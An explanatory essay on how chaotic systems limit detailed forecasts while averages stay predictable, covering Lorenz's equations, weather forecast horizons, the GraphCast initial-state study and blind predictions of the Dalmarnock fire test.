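# Predicting Aggregate Behaviour and Predicting Detail in Complex Systems

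## Two kinds of prediction, shown on a system of three equations

A complex system, such as the atmosphere or a burning room, has many parts that act on one another. Scientists predict such systems with models, which are equations or rules that compute later states from the present one. Models are used to answer two kinds of question, and the same model can be reliable for one kind and useless for the other. The first kind concerns the trajectory, which is the exact sequence of states the system passes through. Whether it will rain on Tuesday afternoon and which wall the flames will reach first are questions of this kind. The second kind concerns an aggregate quantity, which is a number that summarises many states, places or events, such as an average, a total, a count or a frequency.

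Most people meet the difficulty when they ask how anyone can project the climate of 2050 if nobody can forecast the weather of a given day three weeks ahead. Henk Dijkstra's textbook chapter *Predictability* takes up a version of this question, common in the popular media, and treats it as central to the prediction problem. Annan and Connolley (2005), in *Chaos and Climate*, point out that nobody can give the temperature in Swindon at nine in the morning on 23 July 2050, yet July of that year will surely be warmer in Britain than January. They admit that past records are enough to establish this. Predicting a change that the records do not contain is harder. For that it helps to have a system small enough to take apart, in which the detail cannot be predicted beyond a known horizon and anyone with a computer can check what happens to the averages.

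### Three equations for a heated fluid

Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, supplied the standard example. Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took an existing model of convection, the overturning of a fluid layer heated from below, and cut it down to three variables:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − (8/3)z

The dash marks a rate of change, with time in the model's own units. x is proportional to the intensity of the overturning, and its sign gives the direction. y is proportional to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant that matters here is r = 28, the strength of the heating as a multiple of the strength at which convection begins. The equations contain no random numbers, so the present values of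 x, y and z determine all later ones.

The equations have three steady states. One is no convection, and the other two are steady overturning in either direction, with z at 27 and x and y both at about 8.5 or both at about −8.5. Lorenz calculated that steady overturning becomes unstable once r passes 24.74, so at r = 28 all three states are unstable. His computer run began close to no convection, soon approached one of the steady overturning states, and oscillated around it in slowly growing swings. After about 1,650 steps of 0.01 time units, it crossed to the other side. From then on it switched sides at irregular intervals, after one, two, three or more circuits.

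Wherever the system starts, it settles into the same set of states and keeps moving through them. This set is called its attractor, and here it has the shape of two thin wings, about forty units across in x. Friction and heat loss produce it. By Lorenz's figures, a small block of neighbouring states shrinks to 0.00007 of its volume in a single circuit. As it shrinks, the block flattens into a thin sheet and stretches along it. Lorenz had only numerical evidence for this picture. Goluskin (2016) notes in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* that mathematicians have since proved that the attractor exists.

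### How fast a small error grows

The stretching causes chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially until the states are unrelated. Lorenz had come across it by accident in 1961. According to Annan and Connolley, he restarted a run of a simplified atmospheric model from a printout that gave three digits where the computer had stored six, and the new run followed the old one for a while before diverging completely.

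Lorenz plotted each peak of z in the three-equation system against the next peak and found that the points fell on a single tent-shaped curve, apparently steeper than a slope of one everywhere. Each peak therefore almost determines the next, so short forecasts work. But because of the curve's steepness, any error grows from one peak to the next.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which small differences between nearby trajectories grow. An initial error d becomes, on average, d·e^(λt) after a time t, and a positive λ indicates chaos. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) estimated λ for Lorenz's system by tracking two states that started a hundred-millionth of a unit apart, and averaging over 100,000 random starts on the attractor. The estimate was 0.906, within a thousandth of an earlier published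 value. At that rate an error doubles every 0.77 time units, or roughly once per circuit.

To find how long a forecast lasts, one turns the formula round, as *How to test for partially predictable chaos* (2016) does:

T = ln(D/d) / λ

Here D is the separation at which the forecast becomes worthless. Let D be 10 units, a fair fraction of the attractor's width, and let the starting error be one millionth of a unit. Their ratio is ten million, whose natural logarithm is 16.1, and dividing by 0.906 gives 17.8. The error therefore reaches D in about 18 time units, or roughly two dozen circuits. The exact choice of D hardly matters, since doubling it to 20 units raises the result only to 18.6. Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting state extends the horizon by ln(1000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units.

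| Error at the start (units) | Time until it reaches 10 units |
|---|---|
| one thousandth | 10.2 |
| one millionth | 17.8 |
| one billionth | 25.4 |
| one trillionth | 33.0 |

These times rest on an average rate, and Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, warns against assuming that errors grow steadily at such a rate. An error that halves nine times out of ten, and on the tenth grows about half a million times, has the same exponent as an error that doubles at every step. Lorenz's system is less extreme, but Smith mapped the doubling times over its attractor and found that they range from under one time unit to over seven, in an orderly pattern. In some regions, every small error shrinks for a while.

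Because the horizon depends on where the system is, forecasters run a model many times with slightly different starting states or settings. Together these runs, called an ensemble, show the range of outcomes. Smith followed 512 runs of Lorenz's system from starting states that could not be distinguished using the observations. The runs spread apart, drew closer together at about time 0.4, and began to split at about 0.7, as a few crossed to the other wing. By time 2.7 the average of the runs, which is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, lay near x = 0, between the wings, where the system had no chance of being.

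Eventually the ensemble looks like a random draw of states on the attractor, and the forecast has lost its skill. Skill is how much better a forecast is than a simple reference, such as the long-term average. For a single variable, Dijkstra's chapter measures it as 1 − σ²/σ_c², where σ² is the variance of the forecast error and σ_c² is the variable's ordinary variance, so the score falls to zero when the errors are as large as the natural fluctuations. Ensembles also give probabilities, which need to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. If an ensemble gives a 20 per cent chance of a crossing and the crossing occurs, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. As Smith says, calibration can be judged only over a long series of forecasts.

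### What does not depend on the start

Long-run statistics remain predictable. They are how often a system visits each part of its attractor, and the averages that follow from those frequencies. Annan and Connolley describe a test in which changing the starting state of Lorenz's model produces a completely different trajectory, but the statistics of two long runs are indistinguishable. Mathematicians call such a system ergodic. Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012) use the term in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* to mean that the starting state has no effect on averages over infinite time.

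At r = 28, z averages about 23.5 in the numerical runs reported in *Adjoint chaos via cumulant truncation* (Craske, 2018), well below its value of 27 in steady overturning. Some starting states give other averages. A fluid that starts exactly in steady overturning stays there, with z at 27, and infinitely many repeating orbits have averages of their own. But these states and those that lead into them fill zero volume, as Goluskin notes, and the slightest disturbance puts the system back on a chaotic path.

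Some facts about the averages follow without solving the equations at all. Over a time T, the average rate of change of any quantity is its net change divided by T. On a trajectory that stays within bounds the net change stays within bounds too, so this average goes to zero as T grows. Write ⟨ ⟩ for a long-run average, and apply the rule first to z and then to half the square of x:

0 = ⟨z′⟩ = ⟨xy⟩ − (8/3)⟨z⟩, so ⟨xy⟩ = (8/3)⟨z⟩

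0 = ⟨x·x′⟩ = 10(⟨xy⟩ − ⟨x²⟩), so ⟨x²⟩ = ⟨xy⟩

With ⟨z⟩ near 23.5, both of the other averages must be near 62.7. Goluskin derives a family of such relations the same way, and they hold on every trajectory, chaotic or not. In this case, the term (8/3)z must take away from z, over the long run, what the product xy adds to it. The equations also stay the same when the signs of x and y are both reversed, and this symmetry gives one more relation, that x averages zero on chaotic trajectories. We can predict that the system will spend half its time on each wing even if we can't predict which wing it will be on at time 1,000.

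The relations link the averages to one another but do not determine their values, so the figure of 23.5 had to come from running the model. Proofs can still narrow the range. Goluskin credits Malkus with showing that the average of z cannot exceed r − 1 on any trajectory. Much of Goluskin's own paper consists of similar bounds on other averages, several within one per cent of the largest known value.

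### Turning up the heating

The question about 2050 involves a forcing, an outside influence that changes a system's statistics, such as added greenhouse gas. In Lorenz's system, a change in r can act as a forcing. Annan and Connolley ran the model with r at 26 and switched it to 28 halfway through. In close-up, the trajectory looked much the same before and after the switch, but the mean of z and the range containing 95 per cent of its values had both shifted. The response was close to linear, so a further increase to 30 would add about the same shift again.

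In Craske's runs, when r is above the threshold of 24.74, the average of z stays close to r − 4.5, which gives 21.5 at r = 26, 23.5 at 28 and 25.5 at 30. By the relations above, the average of x² must also rise, from about 57 to 63 to 68. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, instead keeps r at 28 and adds a small constant forcing. The outcome is similar. The new attractor overlaps the old one, but the system visits its states with different frequencies.

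A short run would hide these shifts. Craske's averages over 1,000 time units fluctuate visibly from one value of r to the next, and those over 10,000 fluctuate less. This fluctuation is internal variability, which a system produces by itself without any change in forcing. The shifts are even harder to see by comparing trajectories directly, because two runs with the same start and slightly different r separate exponentially, just as two runs with different starts do. According to *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016), this divergence hides the attractor's movement unless the runs are long and the ensemble contains millions of trajectories.

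Engineers face this problem when they calculate the slope of an average against a parameter, because the usual method computes it from the response of a single trajectory. For the average of z against r, the slope is about 1. Wang and colleagues report that the usual method can overshoot by a factor of more than 10^100. *Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems using Unstable Periodic Orbits* (2017) reports a smaller error on one long repeating orbit of Lorenz's system. A calculation that lets the disturbance grow from a fixed start gives a slope of 3017.6, while one that treats the repeating orbit as a whole gives 1.018.

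The error comes from the order of two steps. Craske explains that the averaging time has to go to infinity before the change in r is shrunk; in the opposite order, exponential growth dominates the result. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by no longer fixing the starting state. They look for a trajectory at the new value of r that stays close to the old one throughout, and the small, steady gap between the two gives a usable slope. In the same equations, the trajectory is therefore extremely sensitive to a change in r, while the average responds only moderately.

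Averages do not vary this smoothly in every chaotic system. *Probability density adjoint for sensitivity analysis of the Mean of Chaos* (2013) found that they vary smoothly with the parameter in Lorenz's system but not in the Rössler attractor. Even in Lorenz's system, the straight line does not hold for all r. At r = 24 it gives an average z of 19.5, but a fluid with that heating settles into steady overturning, with z at 23. In a narrow band just below r = 24.74, chaotic motion and steady overturning can both persist. Which of them the system ends in, and therefore even its infinitely long average, depends on the starting state.

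Annan and Connolley write that the model's numbers cannot be applied to the real climate, but that the model does disprove the idea that chaotic weather necessarily prevents climate prediction. One counterexample is enough to disprove that idea, but evidence about the real climate is needed to determine whether it responds as smoothly as the model.

### Lorenz's two kinds of climatic prediction

Lorenz named the two kinds of prediction twelve years after the three equations, and the names are still used. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) defined a climate as the statistics of all the states that occur during a long but finite span of time. A climatic prediction of the first kind is about how those statistics will change as the span moves forward, for example from this decade to the next, so it depends on the order in which states occur. A climatic prediction of the second kind is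 about how the statistics would respond to a changed condition, and does not directly concern the order of states. Lorenz's example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

The answer to the carbon dioxide question is a conditional prediction, a statement of what will happen if certain inputs take given values. Lorenz pointed out that it is not a forecast of any particular century unless somebody also predicts that the doubling will occur. He thought people would want a forecast of the first kind, since the climate would drift somewhat in a hundred years even if carbon dioxide stayed constant. But "lacking sufficient skill", they might have to settle for the second kind.

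How the average of z changes when r rises from 26 to 28 is a question of the second kind. The projection for 2050 is also mostly of the second kind, conditional on an assumed path of emissions. The weather on a day three weeks from now is a point on a trajectory. Failure to forecast it shows that errors in the starting state have grown large, but Lorenz's system shows that such errors can grow to their full size while the long-run averages still respond to the heating in a regular way.

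In Lorenz's paper both kinds of prediction are climatic. Readers often take the first to mean weather and the second to mean climate, because introductions, including Brayshaw's, tend to illustrate the first kind with a weather forecast. Lorenz's own examples of the first kind are whether the next winter will on the whole be colder than normal, and whether the next century will be colder than this one. These questions are about aggregates, and their answers depend on the system's starting state. Dijkstra likewise counts forecasting El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, as a climate prediction of the first kind. Brayshaw treats a seasonal forecast as a mixture of the two kinds. The air changes within days, and the sea surface acts on it as an outside condition that shifts its statistics. The sea surface itself changes slowly, so its starting state matters.

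Averaging alone does not remove the limit on predictions of the first kind. Lorenz argued that an average of a series that never repeats will generally not repeat either, so it too becomes unpredictable at a long enough lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it describes). But the limit can be much further ahead for averages. He suggested that annual means might conceivably be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year means twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

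Predictability here depends on how slowly large errors approach their ceiling, which may have little to do with how fast small errors grow. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as the sea surface, could keep errors below that ceiling for a long time. So could a tendency to stay in one statistical regime for a long time before passing to another, which Lorenz called almost-intransitivity. His extreme example was that one can make an excellent forecast for the next century by predicting no new ice age.

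He concluded from this that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second, a result he thought might be unexpected. If the coming decade can be predicted from the present state, it will depart from the long-run norm in a known way, so a simulation of that decade is a poor sample of the norm. Learning how doubled carbon dioxide affects the climate requires comparing the norm with and without the doubling, so the simulations must run well past the time over which the starting state still matters.

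In the three-equation system, the start matters for a few dozen time units given any ordinary starting error, and Craske's averages over 1,000 units were still uneven. A system in which the start mattered for 1,000 units would need far longer runs. In 1975 the large atmospheric models ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so one simulated century took a year of computing or more. Faster computers have since eased that difficulty for the models. But there is only one run of the Earth itself, and its forcing has been changing throughout.

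## How far ahead the details of the weather can be forecast

The three-equation system has one forecast horizon, because all three of its variables describe the same overturning pattern. The atmosphere, however, has motions of every size, from small cumulus clouds perhaps a kilometre across, to mid-latitude low-pressure storms a thousand kilometres or more across, to broad waves in the westerly winds that stretch around the whole hemisphere. After a day, a forecast may place a storm correctly even if it has misplaced every cloud, so a forecast horizon means little unless it is given for a particular part of the weather.

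Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, estimated how far ahead motions of different sizes can be predicted. He derived an equation for how errors grow at each scale in a two-dimensional fluid, then solved it numerically for a fluid with roughly the extent and energy of the atmosphere. In this fluid, motions the size of cumulus clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, storm-sized motions a few days ahead, and the largest motions a few weeks ahead. Lorenz proposed that reducing the starting error in such a fluid would not lengthen these times unless the error were removed entirely.

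### How an error in a cloud reaches a storm

Lorenz explained the reasoning to a general scientific audience in a 1972 talk called *Predictability*, with a subtitle about whether a butterfly in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. The observing network readily picks up the coarse structure of the weather, and small errors in that structure double in about three days. If those were the only errors, each halving of them would add three days to a forecast, and better instruments could make good forecasts possible several weeks ahead. Errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. This alone would matter little, since nobody tries to forecast individual clouds a week ahead. But once the fine errors are large, they produce errors in the coarse structure. These become appreciable after a day or so, and then grow as if they had been there from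 the start. Halving the errors in the fine structure would therefore extend the forecast of the coarse structure by only hours or less. Lorenz said that the spread of errors from fine to coarse structure was less firmly established than the doubling times.

Simulations with detailed weather models have since shown the physical process by which small differences grow. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages. A tiny disturbance first grows where moist air is rising and its vapour condenses, because condensation releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds no longer match in two runs that started out nearly identical. Gravity waves, which are ripples in the layered air, then carry the differences away from the clouds, and the surrounding winds and pressures adjust to them. Finally, the differences grow within the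 large-scale flow, until after about two weeks even the planetary waves differ between the two runs.

People often illustrate the butterfly effect with the three equations of 1963. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that Lorenz's butterfly belongs to the 1969 paper, and that the two kinds of unpredictability differ in what a better measurement is worth. In the three equations, each thousandfold improvement in the starting state adds the same amount to the horizon, which therefore has no ceiling. In the 1969 argument each improvement adds less than the last. Palmer imagines a model that forecasts storms well for seven days and then halves the width of its grid boxes. If errors in the newly visible features grow twice as fast as errors in the old ones, the finer grid adds three and a half days, the next halving adds one and three quarters, and so on:

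7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The seven days and the factor of one half are round figures for illustration. If each halving adds r times as much as the one before, the total is 7/(1 − r) days, which is finite if r is less than 1. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so r is about 0.63 and the total is about 19 days. If small eddies evolved no faster than large ones, r would be 1 and the total would grow without limit.

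Whether there is a limit therefore depends on how steeply the energy of the wind falls off towards small scales. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the dividing line at an energy spectrum with an exponent of −3, in which halving the wavelength divides the energy by eight. With a shallower spectrum, small errors grow faster than large ones and the horizon is finite. The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model concerns the exponent. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz emphasised results for an exponent of −5/3 at the scale of storms, where theory and observation support −3. At smaller scales, Zhang and colleagues cite growing support for the view that errors behave as his shallower spectrum implies. The evidence for a finite horizon comes mostly from simulations, and Palmer wrote in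 2024 that nobody knew whether the horizon is a strict mathematical property of the equations of fluid motion.

Researchers disagree about whether an actual butterfly could start the process. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied to Palmer that it could not, because friction between air molecules dominates at so small a scale. The forecasting problem exists either way, since whole thunderstorms could go undetected between the weather stations of Lorenz's day. Lorenz's claim was more modest than the popular version. He proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which weather events occur, which would leave the long-run statistics unchanged.

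### Estimates of the limit for large weather patterns

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar two-week figure to an extrapolation from a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled in five days, not to the 1969 paper. Modern estimates come from running a weather model several times from almost identical states and timing how long the runs take to diverge. One run is treated as the real atmosphere, so these experiments assume a perfect model.

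Zhang and colleagues used the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to run ten forecasts from each of six dates, with starting states that differed by a tenth of the uncertainty in the best data then available. One set covered the severe cold that reached northern Europe in January 2016. The standard forecast, issued fifteen days earlier, missed it. A second run, with a change to the starting state probably too small for any future observing system to detect, predicted slightly mild weather over northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures in fact stayed normal or a little above. The team concluded that forecasts of middle-latitude weather were skilful up to about ten days ahead, and that starting states ten times as accurate would extend this by up to five days. They saw much less scope for improving forecasts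 of thunderstorms.

A cleaner test of the 1969 argument is to keep shrinking the starting error and see whether forecasts stop reaching further ahead. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, took twelve real weather situations and reduced the estimated uncertainty in the starting state to 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 per cent of its current size. The whole reduction added four to five days to the forecast horizon, and nearly all of that came with the cut to 10 per cent, as Lorenz's argument implies. If the errors had grown exponentially at a fixed rate, the further cut from 10 per cent to 0.1 would have added twice as much as the cut from 100 to 10. The result depends on how the model represents clouds too small for its 40-kilometre grid. With a scheme that left out their randomness, the horizon for very small starting errors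 was 5 to 10 per cent longer.

Craig and Selz used this work to estimate three forecast horizons for middle-latitude weather patterns in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, presented at ECMWF's *Workshop on data assimilation* (2025) in Bonn that April. They define the horizon as the time at which the energy of the wind differences between forecasts reaches half the level found between unrelated states of the atmosphere. The horizon is 13 days with a perfect model and almost perfect starting data, 8.5 days with a perfect model and today's starting errors, and 7 days with ECMWF's actual model. Better starting data could therefore extend the horizon more than a better model could.

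Craig and Selz's estimate of seven days and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of ten both describe ECMWF forecasts, and much of the difference probably comes from how they measured accuracy. Zhang's team used the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and actual departures from normal and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. By convention, a forecast is useful while this stays above 0.6. They applied it to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. That height varies smoothly from place to place, while the winds contain more fine detail, which forecasts lose sooner.

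Selz and colleagues found that, at current levels of starting error, errors already present in the large-scale flow grow there directly and reach their ceiling before errors from clouds matter much. The fast growth of errors in clouds therefore does not limit forecasts now. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of two winter storms. Lorenz had already blamed forecast errors in 1972 mainly on gaps in the observation of coarse features and on imperfect models.

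### Forecasts made with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast, a Google model that learned to forecast from past weather, with a coarse one-degree grid. Their data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

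For each of 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, they ran a GraphCast forecast from the ERA5 state and measured its error against the weather that followed. They then calculated how a small change in each number of the starting state would affect that error, shifted all the numbers in the direction that reduced it, and ran the forecast again. They started by reducing the error over the first two days, then extended this period three days at a time to fourteen days, with up to a hundred rounds of adjustment at each length. For 61 of the dates they continued to 32 days. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so it did not include the 2020 weather used in these tests.

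At ten days, the adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error by 86 per cent on average, with reductions of 77 to 91 per cent across all attempts. In the 32-day set, the forecast for day 15 was about as accurate as an ordinary GraphCast forecast for day 5. The anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

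The gains shrank when Vonich and Hakim gave the same 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design. Its improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast that day, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two states, six hours apart, that GraphCast starts from, and takes no vertical winds or rainfall as input. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments correct a mixture of errors in ERA5 and errors peculiar to GraphCast. Insofar as they compensate for GraphCast's own errors, the adjusted states are not better descriptions of the atmosphere. In an earlier study of one event, *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), Vonich and Hakim had found similar gains in both models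 and inferred that model error mattered little, but the larger sample did not support that inference.

None of this lets a forecaster predict the weather 30 days ahead. The procedure needs the weather of the following weeks as an input, so it shows that good starting states exist but not how anyone could recognise one in time. Several results suggest that this would be hard. The adjustments are about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in such data, so forecasters could hardly use observations made at the time to tell the adjusted state from many others that fit them equally well. Windows longer than fourteen days required such fine adjustments that Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, even though a 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, already far more than any weather instrument delivers. A standing correction would not help much either, since adding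 the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error over 30 days by only 1 to 2 per cent. The adjustments to temperature and wind also changed almost completely within a few days, so one week's corrections are little guide to the next week's.

Lorenz's three equations are a simpler example of the same point. For any stretch of their trajectory, the true starting state reproduces it, but this does not help a forecaster who can measure that state only to one part in a thousand.

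If errors in small features really ruined every forecast within two weeks, Vonich and Hakim argue, no starting state should keep a model on course for 30 days, least of all a model whose grid contains no small features. GraphCast did, and it followed the real atmosphere, whereas the estimates of Zhang's and Craig's teams come from comparing one model run with another. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that, in the atmosphere, errors in small features affect large ones only weakly.

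Another possible explanation is that the fit may have compensated in advance for the effects of small-scale disturbances. The starting states contain more than ten million adjustable numbers (83 values at each of some 65,000 grid points, at two times), and the record to which Vonich and Hakim fitted them includes whatever those disturbances did to the large-scale weather of a given month. The fit still had to match 64 times as many values as it had numbers to adjust, but those values carry much less independent information than their count implies, because weather is very similar at neighbouring places and hours.

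GraphCast also may not be suitable for measuring the limit, because it lacks the process thought to cause it. Selz and Craig tested six machine-learned models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the fast early growth of errors in a physically consistent way. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found much the same in newer models designed to produce ensembles. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the failure to coarse training data. In a simplified atmosphere with slow and fast variables, they trained a network on only the slow ones, sampled at widely spaced times. The network forecast those variables well, but its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A long forecast horizon in such a model may therefore be partly a product of the model rather than a property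 of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the missing error growth may not be a defect, if it has little effect on the large scales of the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim's checks address some simpler objections. The adjusted forecasts kept close to the natural amount of variation in most variables, which suggests that they did not lower their squared error simply by blurring the weather map. The results also did not depend on ERA5, since twelve trials with a second reconstruction, MERRA-2, gave equal or slightly larger gains. A harder objection is that the procedure may exploit quirks of the neural network, as when an imperceptible change to a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks aim to increase error, whereas their procedure reduces it. But an attacker can also steer a network towards a chosen output, which is close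 to what they did. They also argue that the average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. That is good evidence of a real error in ERA5, but the average adjustment accounts for only a small part of the improvement. In *30-day forecast?*, Voosen's (2025) report for *Science* on an early version of the work, experts also cautioned that the adjusted states might not be true states of the atmosphere.

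Starting a physics-based model from the adjusted states would test the result independently, and Vonich and Hakim list this as future work. Until someone does that, the experiment weakens the claim that two weeks is a proven limit for forecasting large-scale patterns, but it does not establish a longer limit.

### What remains predictable after the daily detail is lost

By a more lenient test, ordinary forecasts reached beyond two weeks some time ago. In *Living with the butterfly effect*, Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015) measured how long the probabilities from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble remained better than those based on past years' weather, using forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013. The table shows the results in days for temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, with details smaller than about 170 kilometres smoothed away.

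| Temperature averaged over | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| 2 days | 25 | 18 | 26 |
| 8 days | more than 28 | 25 | more than 28 |

Averaging over space also lengthens the forecast horizon. Removing details smaller than about 3,000 kilometres raises the 40-minute figure for the southern hemisphere from 16.5 days to 23. These horizons are much longer than Craig and Selz's because they mark the point where the last detectable skill disappears, and Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that few users can benefit from so little skill. Very detailed forecasts, such as those of rain or surface temperature at one place, had a horizon of under ten days.

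Lorenz suggested in 1972 that weekly average temperatures and weekly rainfall totals might be predictable even when whole weather patterns are not. Three or four weeks ahead, forecasters can predict with some skill whether a week is likely to be warmer or colder than usual over a large region, or whether a stationary high is likely to sit over Europe. They cannot forecast the temperature in a given town on the Thursday of that week until a few days before.

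Some of this longer skill comes from slow patterns within the atmosphere. ECMWF's 2013 system could predict the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a belt of tropical rainstorms that moves eastward over several weeks, about 27 days ahead. It could predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a back-and-forth shift in air pressure that controls much of Europe's winter weather, about 13 days ahead, up from 9 a decade earlier.

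The ocean is the main source of predictability for whole seasons. Water stores far more heat than air, so an unusually warm or cold patch of sea can last for months, warming or cooling the air above it. In the tropical Pacific, these patches also move the main areas of rainfall. This alters winds thousands of kilometres away, which changes the odds of different kinds of weather there. Soil moisture and sea ice have similar effects on a smaller scale.

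El Niño forecasts are the clearest success. Buizza and colleagues report that ECMWF's seasonal system, in use from November 2011, could forecast monthly average sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific up to a year ahead. It also had skill in forecasting the monthly level of tropical storm activity across an ocean basin months ahead, but not the track of any one storm. Over such a period, the forecasts in an ensemble diverge on every individual weather system but stay similar, within limits, on how warm the Pacific will be.

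## A furnished room set on fire: what the modellers predicted and what they missed

Engineers who model fires in buildings rarely learn how good their predictions were, because few rooms burn with instruments inside them. Most published tests of fire models compare a simulation with an experiment whose result the modeller already knew, so the modeller could adjust the inputs until the two agreed. A blind prediction, which a modeller makes before seeing the outcome, rules this out. *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) compared seven teams' blind predictions of a fire in a realistically furnished room. The few earlier blind studies had used simple fires and told the modellers how much heat the fire gave off.

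### The room and the teams

In July 2006 José Torero's group at the University of Edinburgh set fire to a living room in a 23-storey tower block in the Dalmarnock district of Glasgow. The room was 3.5 by 4.75 metres and nearly 2.5 metres high. It contained a two-seat foam sofa, two desks with computers and padded chairs, three full bookcases and smaller items, with most of the fuel in the corner away from the window. More than 270 thermocouples, which are electrical thermometers, recorded the air temperature throughout the room. Other instruments measured smoke density, airflow through the openings, and the heat reaching one wall and the ceiling.

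The fire began in a wastepaper basket filled with newspaper and heptane, a liquid fuel. It spread to a blanket hanging over the arm of the sofa and then to the cushions, which were alight after nine seconds, according to *Test One* (Abecassis Empis, 2007). For about four and a half minutes only the sofa and the things around it burned. At 275 seconds the nearest bookcase caught fire, and 25 seconds later the room reached flashover, when almost everything combustible in a room ignites. At 800 seconds Torero broke a window pane from outside, which gave the fire more air. Firefighters put the fire out after 19 minutes.

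The seven teams came from universities, consultancies and research centres, and all used fire models in their work. They received the dimensions of the flat, a measured plan of the furniture, 50 photographs, a description of every item and the time the window pane broke. They also received a laboratory measurement of the heat from a burning replica of the sofa, which the Edinburgh group had put out when a third of it had burned. The Edinburgh modellers submitted their inputs before the test. The other teams knew from press reports and a short video that the fire had spread, but had not seen the measurements. Rein's group asked everyone to forecast the fire as accurately as possible, without the safety margins that engineers use in design.

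The teams submitted ten simulations. Eight used the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS), which divides the space into small cells and calculates how air, smoke and heat move between them. The other two used CFAST, a much simpler zone model that treats each room as a layer of hot smoke above a layer of cooler air. The FDS runs took between 19 and 170 hours to simulate a 19-minute fire, while the CFAST runs took a few seconds.

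### The blind predictions

The table gives two results for each run, using the study's own labels.

| Run | Model | Time to flashover (seconds) | Highest average smoke temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | CFAST | 850 | 790 |
| A2 | FDS | 780 or 290 | 500 |
| B | FDS | 840 | 690 |
| C | CFAST | never | 200 |
| D1 | FDS | 200 | 720 |
| D2 | FDS | 80 | 1,150 |
| E1 | FDS | 180 | 900 |
| E2 | FDS | 180 | 610 |
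| F1 | FDS | 720 | 590 |
| F2 | FDS | 850 | 720 |
| Measured | | 300 | 750 |

The published predictions of flashover time for run A2 conflict. *A Priori Modelling of Fire Test One* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2007) gives 780 seconds, but Rein and colleagues listed 290 seconds in 2009. The 780-second figure is more likely, because the 2009 paper also states that no run predicted the time accurately, and 290 seconds would have been close to the actual five minutes. If so, five runs predicted flashover at 12 to 14 minutes, four predicted it at 80 to 200 seconds, and one predicted that it would never happen.

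The predicted peak temperatures look better. Seven were too low and three too high, but four came within 10 per cent of the measured 750 °C. Three of those four runs still got the course of the fire wrong, reaching flashover about nine minutes late. One of the three, a CFAST run, took only seconds to compute. The mean of all ten peaks is 687 °C, 8 per cent below the measurement, but this owes a good deal to luck, because much larger individual errors happened to cancel. The same happened in 2007, when Rein and colleagues gave different peaks for several runs, with a mean 10 per cent above the measurement.

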